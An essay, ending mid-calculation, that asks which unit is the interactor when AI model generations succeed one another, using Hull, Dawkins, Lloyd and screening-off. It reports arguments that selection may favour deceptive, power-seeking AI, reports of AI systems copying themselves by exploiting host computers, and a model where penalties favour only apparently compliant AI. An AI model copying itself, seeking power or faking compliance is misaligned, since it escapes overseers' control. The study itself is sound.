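# Which unit is the interactor when AI model generations succeed one another

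## What is an interactor, and what does it mean for one AI model to succeed another?

In evolutionary theory, an interactor is a thing that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some structures to leave more copies than others. The philosopher of biology David Hull introduced the term in 1980, during a dispute about what natural selection selects. Biologists and philosophers have since looked for interactors among genes, organisms, groups of organisms and whole species, and Hull extended his scheme to scientific ideas. AI models are another case. A developer releases a model and soon replaces it with another that inherits something from it. The interactor in that process could be a saved state of the model inside the laboratory, the product that people use, the company, or the character that the model presents to its users.

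### The dispute over units of selection

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that in species that reproduce sexually, selection must be selection of genes. He reasoned that selection takes many generations, and only something that leaves copies of itself can last through all of them. A sexual organism passes on a shuffled half of its genes and then dies, so no organism ever recurs. In Godfrey-Smith's retelling (*The Replicator in Retrospect*, 2000), Dawkins thought organisms and groups were as fleeting as clouds or dust storms.

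Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, replied in 1977 that selection acts on whole organisms and cannot act directly on a single gene. It could do so only if each gene made its own separate part of the organism, which biologists know is not how development works.

Dawkins and Gould could both appeal to Richard Lewontin's 1970 account, in which natural selection needs variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Dawkins was strict about heredity, while Gould cared about the connection with survival and reproduction. Godfrey-Smith credits Hull with seeing that people used the phrase "unit of selection" for two different roles. In Hull's 1988 wording, a replicator passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications. An interactor "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment" in a way that causes replication to be differential, meaning that some replicators leave more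 copies than others.

The peppered moth is the standard example. Godfrey-Smith uses it, and so does Suárez and Lloyd's *Units of Selection*. When industrial smoke darkened the trees, birds found dark moths harder to spot than pale ones, and more of the dark moths lived to breed. The birds interacted with whole moths, but the gene for wing colour was what passed largely intact to the next generation. The moth is therefore the interactor and the gene is the replicator, so asking for "the" unit of selection combines a question about interactors with one about replicators.

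Hull thought such cases were a poor model for much of the living world, because so many organisms reproduce without sex. A bacterium that divides passes on nearly all of its structure, so on Hull's view it can be both replicator and interactor, whereas Dawkins would count only its genome as the replicator. AI models are more like the bacterium than the moth in this respect, since an engineer can copy an entire model.

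In 1980 Hull required a replicator to pass on its structure directly and an interactor to interact with its environment directly, but by 1988 he had dropped "directly" from both definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) keeps the older wording and describes an interactor as an entity on which selection acts directly. The difference doesn't matter for moths, but it does matter wherever something stands between a candidate interactor and its environment, as a company's app stands between a model and its users.

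Dawkins used a similar term, "vehicle", for a fairly discrete body that houses replicators and works like a machine for preserving and spreading them. He first gave vehicles as important a part in selection as replicators, but came to think them less and less fundamental, and in 1994 he wrote that he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) adds a more useful objection, which is that replicators need not sit inside the thing that promotes them, or build it by anything like the growth of an embryo. Hull's term "interactor" assumes neither, so it fits AI models better, because much of what developers carry over from one model to the next, such as training programs, is not inside the product they sell.

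Hull (1988), in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, wanted an account of selection general enough to cover biological evolution, the immune system's response to invaders and cultural learning, but narrow enough to exclude lead balls rolling down a slope. He treated scientific concepts as lineages connected by descent, and argued that scientific ideas had changed much too fast for changes in gene frequency to explain. AI models also form lineages if something passes from model to model. Whether a deliberate human choice can count as selection is a separate question.

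### Two questions that Hull did not separate

Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher of biology, noticed that people who argued about units of selection often had something else in mind than copying or interacting. Some wanted to know who benefits in the long run. Others wanted to know which entity bears the adaptation, or, in her later vocabulary, manifests it. With Hull's two roles this makes four questions:

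- What is the interactor?
- What is the replicator?
- Who is the beneficiary?
- What manifests the adaptation?

The answers can differ within a single case. A worker bee's barbed sting kills the bee that uses it and protects the colony, so Suárez and Lloyd say the colony manifests that adaptation. In the moths, selection produced no new mechanism. It made existing dark moths common, whereas Darwin's finches ended up with beaks of a shape their ancestors did not have. The moths were still interactors. So an interactor need not be well designed, and good design in a thing is weak evidence that selection acted on that thing.

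Godfrey-Smith accepts that these intuitions drove much of the debate but doubts that all of them track facts. He thinks there are facts about which entities a trait has helped to survive and multiply, but no further fact about who "ultimately" benefits. Suárez and Lloyd have since cut the list to three, leaving out the beneficiary. Godfrey-Smith went further in 2009, when he denied that the question about units was ambiguous at all. He argued that the units are simply the members of whatever population is undergoing selection. For AI models, the separation seems worth keeping because the answers can easily differ. A company's shareholders may gain most from a new model, and the new model may show the improved skill, but neither fact identifies the thing whose interactions with its surroundings determined that this line of models would continue.

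Gould and Lloyd (1999) similarly argue in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection* that many biologists confuse bookkeeping with causality. Genes provide the best record of evolutionary change because they copy so faithfully, but a record does not cause the changes it tracks. Likewise, counts of a model's downloads or running copies show what spread, but not why.

### How a developer makes a model generation

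A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers usually begin with pretraining. They set the weights at random and then adjust them over weeks or months so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. At intervals they save the weights as a checkpoint, which they can test, release, train further or discard.

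Pretraining produces a network that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant by training it on examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, and setting it tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming problems. Much of the model's persona, the stable character that users come to recognise, comes from this stage.

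Teams try different mixtures of data and rewards, so a developer typically has several candidate models to choose from. It runs them through standard tests, compares their answers side by side, checks them for dangerous abilities and picks one. It drops the others or keeps them for more training.

A developer releases the chosen checkpoint as a product with a name, a price, an interface, tools, safeguards and usually standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The same checkpoint can serve in several products, and a developer can replace the checkpoint without changing the product's name. Users reach the checkpoint only through these products, and under Hull's 1980 wording this indirect contact counts against it as the interactor in the market. His 1988 wording leaves the question open. The objection is much weaker inside the laboratory, where engineers test the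 checkpoint itself.

The sequence ends with retirement, when the developer withdraws the product and moves its users to another. The weights may stay in storage for years afterwards, and where the developer has published them, other people's copies keep running regardless of what the developer decides.

The order is less tidy in practice, since one pretraining run can feed several rounds of post-training, and a model that is never released can help train one that is. A model generation here is one round of training and release, so OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are separate generations. One generation succeeds another when it replaces it and inherits something from earlier models. A line is a series of generations connected by inheritance. It corresponds to what Hull called an "evolver", the lineage that changes as a result of selection on interactors. The 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia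 of Philosophy's entry on units of selection explains the term. Calling the line the evolver doesn't settle which unit is the interactor.

### What a later model can inherit

At least five kinds of thing can pass from one generation to the next.

- **Weights.** Engineers can copy them exactly and continue training from them, though a new pretraining run that starts from random numbers takes none over.
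- **Code and methods.** The training programs, the settings and the staff's knowledge of what worked usually survive from one run to the next, with revisions.
- **Data.** A developer can reuse its text collection, its human ratings and its test tasks, and can add text that an earlier model wrote.
- **Written specifications of character.** Some developers set out in a document how their models should behave, train towards it, and amend it between generations.
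- **A name and its reputation.** A new model released under an old name starts with the trust, or the distrust, that earlier models earned.

Nothing on the list copies itself, but Hull's definition does not require a replicator to do its own copying. Lewontin made the same complaint about genes, which depend on a complex machinery of proteins. But if anything that reappears in each generation counts as a replicator, then so do human thumbs, as critics of the idea have pointed out. A turn of phrase that every model from one company overuses may reappear in the same way, because the same data and methods produce it afresh each time. Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed a stricter test in 1996, part of which is that each copy must be made from the one before. Weights meet this requirement when training continues from them, and so does a specification that staff edit from the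 previous version. Reputation meets it less clearly, since it consists of users' opinions and nobody copies it from a file.

A model trained from scratch is hard to classify because it may behave much like its predecessor without inheriting any of its weights. Suárez and Lloyd's term "reconstitutor" may fit this case. It refers to a unit that each generation recreates without copying and without any transfer of material. Their example is the vampire bat together with its gut microbes. Applying the term to retrained models extends their idea, and would need evidence that the likeness comes from the earlier model and not simply from the public text on which every developer trains.

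### Fitness, and why the replicator comes first

Fitness here means how much a candidate contributes to later models, for example the number of successors that developers build on it. Popularity, revenue and test scores may raise fitness, but they are not fitness itself. Dawkins called the DNA in a chicken's egg a "germ-line" replicator, because it may have an endless line of descendants, and the DNA in the chicken's wing a "dead-end" replicator. A company may run thousands of copies of a model's weights to answer users, and almost all of them are dead-end replicators. A copy that researchers train further is a germ-line replicator.

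The measure is crude. Biologists usually estimate expected success from many individuals, but a developer may build only two or three successors in a line, so luck can be mistaken for merit.

Fitness also has no value until someone says what is being counted. Suppose a developer has three checkpoints, A, B and C, and later releases two more models. It released A, which the public liked, and both later models bear A's name. It never released B, but both later models started from B's weights. It dropped C after a poor result in safety tests, but had already used C to write worked solutions to mathematics problems, which went into the training data of one later model. A has a fitness of two if we count names, B has two if we count weights, and C has one if we count training data, and in each case the other two checkpoints have none.

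The choice of replicator also affects which things could be the interactor. If the replicator is the name, selection depended on how the public responded, and the released product or the company behind it is a natural candidate. If the replicator is the weights, selection took place among checkpoints under test, and users may have had no part in it. This follows from Hull's definition, which identifies an interactor by its effect on replication, so one must first say what replicates. Several nested candidates may still remain after that, and Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson complained in 1994 that Hull's concept was too imprecise to decide between them.

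Godfrey-Smith has argued that evolution by natural selection does not need replicators, only that offspring resemble their parents to some degree. Biologists express this resemblance as heritability, roughly the slope of a line that relates the average value of a trait in offspring to its value in their parents. In the absence of environmental differences, perfect copying gives a slope of one, and any slope above zero leaves room for evolution. This suits retrained models better than strict copying does. But heritability is always measured for a particular trait, so doing without replicators does not remove the need to say in what respect the later model resembles the earlier one. The answer might be skill at programming or manner towards users, and a developer can keep one while changing the other.

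## Is it selection at all if people decide which model comes next?

A developer's staff have a plan when they compare candidate models and pick the one to continue, unlike the birds that ate the pale moths. If selection must be undirected, then model succession is not selection and has no interactor. The usual test for a doubtful case is Lewontin's three conditions.

### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's argument

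In Lewontin's 1970 wording, a population evolves by natural selection when:

- its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour;
- members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments;
- parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations.

The conditions for selection do not require genes or living matter. In 1985 Lewontin restated them without the word "phenotype" (an organism's observable traits). He also left open where the variation comes from and why some variants do better than others.

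The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who dispute his conclusions, summarise his case in *The Selfish Machine?*: there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features more than others. Hendrycks argued that natural selection tends to make organisms selfish, because altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where partners return favours. He predicted that companies and governments trying to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective AI agents and hand more and more decisions to them, and he expected those agents to be deceptive and hungry for power.

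His premise easily holds for model succession. A developer's checkpoints differ, the developer builds on some and drops others, and later models resemble the ones they came from in at least some respects. But maize also meets Lewontin's conditions when a farmer sows seed from the tallest plants, so meeting them is weak evidence about what sort of thing the process will produce.

### Domesticated models

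Boudry and Friederich accept the premise but reject the prediction. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. He placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully members copy, whether some parts specialise in reproduction, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Animals that reproduce sexually are close to the centre. Most computer viruses are marginal, because they spread at different rates but have no source of mutation. Human empires are also marginal, because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

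AI development differs from the central cases of selection in how variation arises. An enzyme that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair cut that rate at least a hundredfold. Copies of computer files contain hardly any errors, and Hendrycks didn't say whether the variation among AI systems would come from copying mistakes or from designers. Engineers also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich think it matters more whether selection is guided than whether variation is. Even if every change were random, the people choosing among the results would determine which traits spread.

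Boudry and Friederich turn to domestication. Biologists most often distinguish domesticated from undomesticated animals by who controls their reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People fully control the "reproduction" of AI systems, in the sense that they decide which ones to develop, approve and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models and making slightly varied copies of itself.

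Domestication can produce the reverse of what Hendrycks feared. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they often kill a dog that attacks people or keep it from breeding. This process meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, yet it produces a docile animal. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks used the minimal definition of selection to start his argument and then drew conclusions that hold only for blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks had explained that he ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they say it is crucial for forecasting traits.

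Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, and those systems would still be domesticated. They also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning. If AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves with variation, they would be feral, and blind selection could well produce the traits he described.

Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks seems right, but their agreement with him that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions matters more for the question about interactors. Whether to call breeding "natural" selection is, as they say, a verbal matter.

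### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels write that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

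The distinction is close to the one between domesticated and feral, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry more about the border. They think some research methods are starting to cross it, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program takes an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether that version does something useful. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a commentary for PNAS, that this is breeding because people chose the programming tests that decide which agents have offspring. The program does show, however, that people can control the criteria without controlling each reproduction, since nobody approves the individual agents. In the succession of commercial models, staff still control both.

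*Evolvable AI* also gives three objections to the comparison with domestic animals. Breeders chose animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which do not affect people's control over them, whereas developers choose AI systems for cognitive ability, which may affect control. When developers publish a model's weights, many hobbyists, users and competitors copy and modify it. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Selection also acts at several stages, so a platform may favour engaging models after the developer has favoured docile ones.

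Boudry answered that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced most domestic varieties without any central programme. On ability, he pointed to chess computers, which have far outstripped grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. The chess comparison is weak because a chess program acts only on a board. His point about breeders is stronger, but it concerns whether the result will be selfish and does not answer the point about stages. If a laboratory and a platform apply different criteria, the thing that meets the first environment need not be the one that meets the next.

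PNAS published the commentary in July 2026 with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people will have to judge ever more complex systems by their outward behaviour, which is a poor way to catch rare catastrophic failures. They also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They concede that this copying is not itself a result of evolution, but say that it opens the way to an ecosystem. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want regulators to plan for the worst case.

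In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepted the point about outward behaviour but denied that it was new, since dog breeders worked for millennia without knowledge of genetics. In a separate letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) raised a more practical difficulty: regulators cannot use the distinction until someone says how to measure where a breeder setting ends. Neither side disputes that the large developers are currently breeders, but they disagree about how long that will last.

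### A committee as an environment

Hull's definition of an interactor puts no limit on what the environment may contain. Suppose a collector takes over from the birds and kills every pale moth he can find because he prefers dark ones. His preference explains why dark moths do well, but the moth is still the interactor because whole moths still live or die by their colour.

A release committee can choose among checkpoints much as a breeder chooses among dogs. Knowing that a breeder wants floppy ears does not tell us whether she judged single dogs, whole litters or the reputation of a kennel, and we need to know which to identify the interactor. One might still object that human intentions make the vocabulary of selection redundant. Boudry and Friederich say something like this about "selfish" genes. One could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders into copying them, but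 the breeders' liking for floppy ears explains the same facts without the fiction. This objection works against treating genes as schemers, but calling something an interactor does not imply that it schemes.

Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes with approval, makes a different objection, that selection in machine learning operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. He may be right about survival, because a discarded checkpoint has no stake in the decision. But developers copy the things on his list, which makes them possible replicators. Researchers find out which of two architectures is better by training a model with each and comparing the models. They cannot score an architecture or a single parameter by itself, much as Gould said that selection cannot act directly on a single gene. Drexler's remark about compound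 systems is a bigger problem for Hull's criterion. A product may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting unified entity behind them, and then it is unclear whether any cohesive whole is present.

A committee that chooses the next model changes the environment in which selection happens. Unlike a bird hunting moths, it usually reacts to a record of the model's behaviour, such as test scores and safety reports. A model that does well on those tests but badly elsewhere will still go forward, so the relevant environment can be much narrower than the world in which the model will work. Staff can also reject a plan before anyone has built the model. Choosing between plans is design rather than selection, because an unbuilt model has not interacted with anything, even if that choice shapes the lineage more than any later test.

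A developer may drop a good checkpoint because it wants the chips for another project. That checkpoint was not an interactor in the decision, since it would have been dropped whatever it had done. This is Godfrey-Smith's point about whether success depends on a member's own features, and it seems to be the most serious limit on treating model succession as selection. Such accidents tend to average out among thousands of moths, but not among a developer's two or three candidates. If the interactor were the company, the committee that chooses the model would be part of the interactor, not its environment.

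### Designed leaps and borrowing

Model succession may fail Lewontin's third condition. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems may be replaced wholesale, with large parts designed from scratch. They also note that in the central Darwinian cases, traits pass only from parents to offspring, so lines of descent form a branching tree. Companies take ideas from one another's products, especially where some publish their work, so these lines merge and natural selection "loses traction".

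An example with three lines, A, B and C, helps show how much borrowing would do this. Their current models score 60, 70 and 80 on a programming test. The table gives their successors' scores if no developer borrows, if each borrows part of the leading method, and if all adopt it completely.

| Line | Current model | Successor, no borrowing | Successor, some borrowing | Successor, full borrowing |
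|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Heritability (slope) | | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If lines borrow no methods from one another, a one-point gap between two current models becomes a one-point gap between their successors. With full borrowing the gap vanishes, and which line survives no longer matters for programming skill, so selection among lines has stopped for this trait. But the leading method has spread from one line to three because a model that used it scored 80. The method was the replicator, and C's current model was plausibly the interactor. Borrowing moved the copying from whole lines to methods, much as gene exchange between bacteria lets a single gene spread through many lineages. Boudry and Friederich mention gene exchange as a natural case of tangled descent.

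Large leaps between generations do not necessarily remove heredity. If every developer adds the same large improvement to what it already has, the slope stays at one, however large the improvement. If the improvements vary at random, the slope is still one on average, but the scatter around it grows, which makes the relation easy to miss when there are only a few lines. Heredity disappears only if the trait in the new model does not depend on the old model at all. So the objection is strong for weights across a new pretraining run, but weak where engineers continue training an old checkpoint.

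One could also drop the requirement of heredity. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* reports simulations meant to show that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce. On this view, it is enough that interactions with the environment change which variants are present over time. Change in a market where products merely persist or disappear could then still be called selection, but the products wouldn't be interactors in Hull's sense, because he defined the interactor by its effect on replication.

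### Units smaller than a line, and one larger

Two recent papers apply selection to AI with a unit much smaller than a series of model generations. In one, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT treat the individual as an "AI instance", the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference model. A large deployed model therefore contains several instances, and population size measures computing power. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment.

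Each instance either spends some of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned action, or spends everything on its own replication. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared weights or infrastructure, hits a whole lineage. People may then restore the instances they favour. In the simplest case they restore only aligned instances, they offer no other reward, and the lineage cannot restore itself. Let *p* be the chance of a shock in each generation, *c* the fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up, and *f* the share of instances that act in the aligned way. An aligned instance leaves *h* offspring after a shock, and a self-directed one leaves *m* in a normal generation. The lineage's expected growth rate is then

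*p* log(*f h*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *f c*)).

The first term rises with *f* because only aligned instances survive a shock, and the second falls because alignment uses resources in normal times. Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = *p*/*c*, capped at one. If shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment takes up a tenth of an instance's resources, selection favours a lineage in which a fifth of the instances are aligned.

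The result depends on people judging well. If they restore an aligned instance with probability 0.9 and a self-directed one with probability 0.1, Lo and Zhao's full formula, with the same shocks and costs, gives a share of about 8%. The share falls to zero once the first probability drops below roughly 0.86 and the second rises to match. They also find that when people penalise models on imperfect evidence, heavy penalties can favour models that only look compliant. Human choice is part of the environment and doesn't stop selection from occurring, though it sometimes rewards the wrong thing.

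Lo and Zhao do not claim that a quantum of compute is an interactor, and their mathematics gives a reason to doubt it. A mixture of aligned and self-directed instances is best only if the instances act separately. If a whole lineage acted as one, a lineage that always did the same thing would nearly always grow faster than one that mixed the two. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that independence is an approximation when a large deployed copy comprises several instances acting together. In that case the instance is a convenient measure of quantity, and the deployed copy has the better claim to being a cohesive unit.

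A model that can operate a computer may copy its own weight file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) argues that this is not evolution, because the copy is exact and selection needs variation. Müller and colleagues treat such copying as a sign that an ecosystem is near, and Hintze's argument weakens that inference. But if several different models copied themselves exactly, selection could still make one of them common, as it did with the dark moths, though it could produce nothing new.

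Hintze built language models that reproduce imperfectly. Each has a "genome", a string of text that is first run as a program to train a new model and also serves as that model's training text. The new model writes out the string from memory, and its errors are mutations. The surrounding software runs the same steps for every model and does not select among them, whereas in an ordinary genetic algorithm an outside program copies and alters the candidates. The first model had about 1.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a genome of 1,791 bytes. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was lethal, because almost any change breaks a program. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, one harmless mutation appeared, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

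Later experiments showed that selection can improve such models. It also lowers their mutation rates, and a language model can reduce its own to zero, after which it stops evolving. Hintze calls the language model itself the replicator, but Hull's terms suggest that the replicator is the text, which passes largely intact from one generation to the next. The weights form anew each time, like a body. The trained model succeeds or fails at producing a working genome, so it is the interactor. This case is clearer than any at a commercial developer because nobody chooses which model comes next. Hintze concludes that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

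Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, has proposed a unit larger than any model. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argued that a person and an AI device could become a single evolutionary individual if children inherited devices carrying their parents' algorithms. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he adds that businesses could reproduce in a similar way if portable AI systems carried their routines into new organisations. He does not think this has happened. He says today's language models show "persistence without descent" because developers retrain and update them without any independent reproduction, although he allows that improvements accumulate within a lineage. A composite of people and AI therefore cannot have decided that GPT-5 would follow GPT-4, because no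 such composite reproduces yet.

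## How can one tell which of several nested units is the interactor?

A checkpoint runs inside a product, and the product belongs to a company, so the three units are nested. When a developer builds its next model on that checkpoint, the checkpoint has usually passed its tests, the product has sold and the company has stayed in business, so all three seem to have succeeded together. Sober and Wilson, in *A Critical Review of Philosophical Work on the Units of Selection Problem*, complained that Hull's definition of an interactor was too loose for hard cases like this. Godfrey-Smith agrees that it is difficult to apply when there are rival candidates, though he thinks it cleared up a good deal of confusion.

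Part of the difficulty is a dispute over whether a gene's effects can be averaged across settings. A gene may help its bearer in one setting and harm it in another. If biologists can legitimately average those effects and treat the result as a real causal power of the gene, they can describe nearly all of evolution gene by gene, which leaves little for larger interactors to explain. They can't do this if averaging distorts the real causes. Godfrey-Smith reports that the long debate never reached a consensus. The same question arises with checkpoints, since a correct record of how a certain kind of checkpoint does on average across all companies may still leave out what the companies contributed.

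### Does the candidate hold together?

An interactor has to act as a cohesive whole. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2012), in *Biological individuality*, point out that Hull used cohesion in two senses. He counted a species as cohesive if its members had fairly consistent, recognisable traits, even if they were alike because each had separately faced the same conditions. But when he wrote about selection, he called interactors "functionally organized systems", which implies that their parts act on one another. All the chat models now on sale might be cohesive in the looser sense, since developers train them for similar uses and they behave much alike. They are not cohesive in the stricter sense, because each would work as well without the others.

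Ereshefsky and Pedroso prefer the stricter sense. Their test case is the biofilm, a community of bacteria, often of several species, that lives in a slime the bacteria make. The slime traps and digests nutrients and keeps out antibiotics, and the bacteria exchange chemical signals and genes. Ereshefsky and Pedroso think a biofilm is a good candidate for an interactor, even though it ranks low on Godfrey-Smith's account of individuals. That account rests on reproduction, and a biofilm has no single parent because its members come from different places at different times.

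An example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon shows what interaction among parts adds. A dented car stays dented until someone repairs it. When the car's shadow passes over a broken railing, the shadow changes shape only while it is on the railing, because the shadow's earlier state does not produce its later one. The parts must also interact in a way that matters for the outcome. Bill Clinton and the Rock of Gibraltar attract each other by gravity, but that does not make them an individual in natural selection.

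Hull also required that an interactor's dealings with its environment have a "unitary effect" on the replicators inside it. For example, an organism that starves before it can breed passes on none of its genes. The species in an ecological community also depend on one another, but some can thrive while others decline, so Hull did not count the community as an interactor. Ereshefsky and Pedroso accept that this condition is a matter of degree, and argue that biofilms meet it better than other partnerships between species do.

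A checkpoint meets both conditions easily. Its weights work together to produce each answer, and engineers continue or delete them all together. A product meets the conditions less well. Its model, search tool and safety filter affect one another's output, but the developer can withdraw the product and reuse its model in another. A company's departments also depend on one another, but the company can flourish while it ends one of its lines.

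Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2015), in *What Biofilms Can Teach Us about Individuality*, later acknowledged that outside forces may provide some of the cohesion. They cite experiments by Brockhurst, Buckling and Gardner on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One strain uses resources to make a material that lets a biofilm form at the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Another strain lives in the biofilm without helping to build it. When the experimenters rarely disturbed the colonies, the second strain multiplied. The first strain's share was highest at an intermediate rate of disturbance, so the environment helped keep the group cooperative.

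Ereshefsky and Pedroso do not settle whether outside forces alone could make a group cohesive. If they could, any set of models facing the same regulations would be cohesive, and the test would exclude very little. In the experiments, the bacteria still built the biofilm together, and the disturbance only limited cheating.

Requiring cohesion can rule out loose collections, but a checkpoint and the company that owns it may both be cohesive. To choose between them, we need to know whose features determined which checkpoints had successors.

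### Which candidate predicts success?

Suppose companies A and B have four checkpoints each. Three of A's checkpoints and one of B's have a trait, say skill at operating a computer. A checkpoint's fitness is the number of successors that developers build on it, and the average fitness is one.

In case 1, each checkpoint with the trait leaves two successors and the others leave none. In case 2, every checkpoint at A leaves 1.5 successors and every checkpoint at B leaves 0.5, whether or not it has the trait. (The fractions are averages over many imagined repetitions of the same situation.) In both cases, A's checkpoints leave six successors in total and B's leave two.

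The philosopher Robert Brandon proposed in the 1980s to settle such questions with a relation from probability theory called screening off. One fact, *c*, screens off another, *k*, from an outcome *n* if

P(*n* | *c*, *k*) = P(*n* | *c*), but P(*n* | *c*, *k*) ≠ P(*n* | *k*).

In words, once we know *c*, learning *k* does not change the probability of *n*, but if we know only *k*, learning *c* does change it. If someone painted one of the pale moths dark, birds would overlook it as they overlook any dark moth, whatever its genes. Colour therefore screens off the genes for colour from survival. Brandon used this kind of reasoning to support the view, held by Gould and the biologist Ernst Mayr, that selection acts on the organism.

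In case 1, let *n* be that a checkpoint leaves successors, *c* that it has the trait, and *k* that it belongs to company A. A checkpoint with the trait is certain to leave successors at either company, so P(*n* | *c*, *k*) and P(*n* | *c*) are both 1. Three in four of A's checkpoints leave successors, so P(*n* | *k*) is 0.75. The checkpoint's trait therefore screens off its company.

For case 2 we can use expected numbers of successors in place of probabilities. A checkpoint at A leaves 1.5 successors on average, whether or not it has the trait. If we know only that a checkpoint has the trait, we should expect 1.25 successors, because three of the four checkpoints with the trait belong to A. So here the company screens off the trait.

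Other philosophers criticized Brandon's use of screening-off. Brandon addressed three of Sober's criticisms in *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection*. *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995) called Brandon's account suggestive but ultimately unsuccessful, and proposed a revision. Hitchcock argued in *Screening-off and Visibility to Selection* (1997) that the account fails as a reconstruction of Mayr's and Gould's claims.

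Screening off can pick out something that is not the interactor. Suppose an AI laboratory builds on every checkpoint whose test report is clean and on no others, and that good checkpoints get a clean report with probability 0.9 and poor ones with probability 0.2. A checkpoint with a clean report is certain to be built on, whatever its quality, whereas a checkpoint known only to be good has a 0.9 chance. The report therefore screens off the checkpoint's quality, but it is not the interactor, just as the light that travels from a moth's wing to a bird's eye is not. In a chain of causes, the link nearest to the outcome tends to screen off the earlier ones, so screening off is more useful for comparing a whole with its parts than for comparing steps in one process.

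It also needs checkpoints from the same company that differ in the trait. If all of A's checkpoints had the trait and none of B's did, no calculation could separate the trait's effect from the company's. This may often happen, since a company is likely to train its candidates in similar ways.

### The Price equation

Screening off gives a yes or a no. Biologists often want to know how much of a change belongs to each level, and for this many use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, sets it out in its simplest form. Let *z* be the value of a trait in an individual and *w* the individual's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the average number. Selection then changes the average value of the trait by

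Cov(*w*, *z*),

the covariance of fitness and trait. To find it, take the average of *w* times *z* and subtract the product of their separate averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. For a trait that is either present or absent, *z* is 1 or 0, and its average is the share of individuals that have it.

In case 1 the average of the product *wz* is 1, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5. Selection raises the share with the trait from half to all. The equation in this form covers only selection, not heredity, which determines whether the successors keep the trait.

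In 1972 Price showed that the covariance splits into two parts when a population consists of groups. For groups of equal size,

Cov(*w*, *z*) = average of Cov(*w*, *z*) within each group + Cov(*W*, *Z*),

where *W* and *Z* are the average fitness and average trait value of each group. It is tempting to read the first part as selection among individuals and the second as selection among groups, and several biologists did. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, used the split to show how several models of selection in divided populations are related.

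For the two companies, A has an average trait value of 0.75 and an average fitness of 1.5, while B has 0.25 and 0.5. The part between companies is therefore

(0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) / 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.125.

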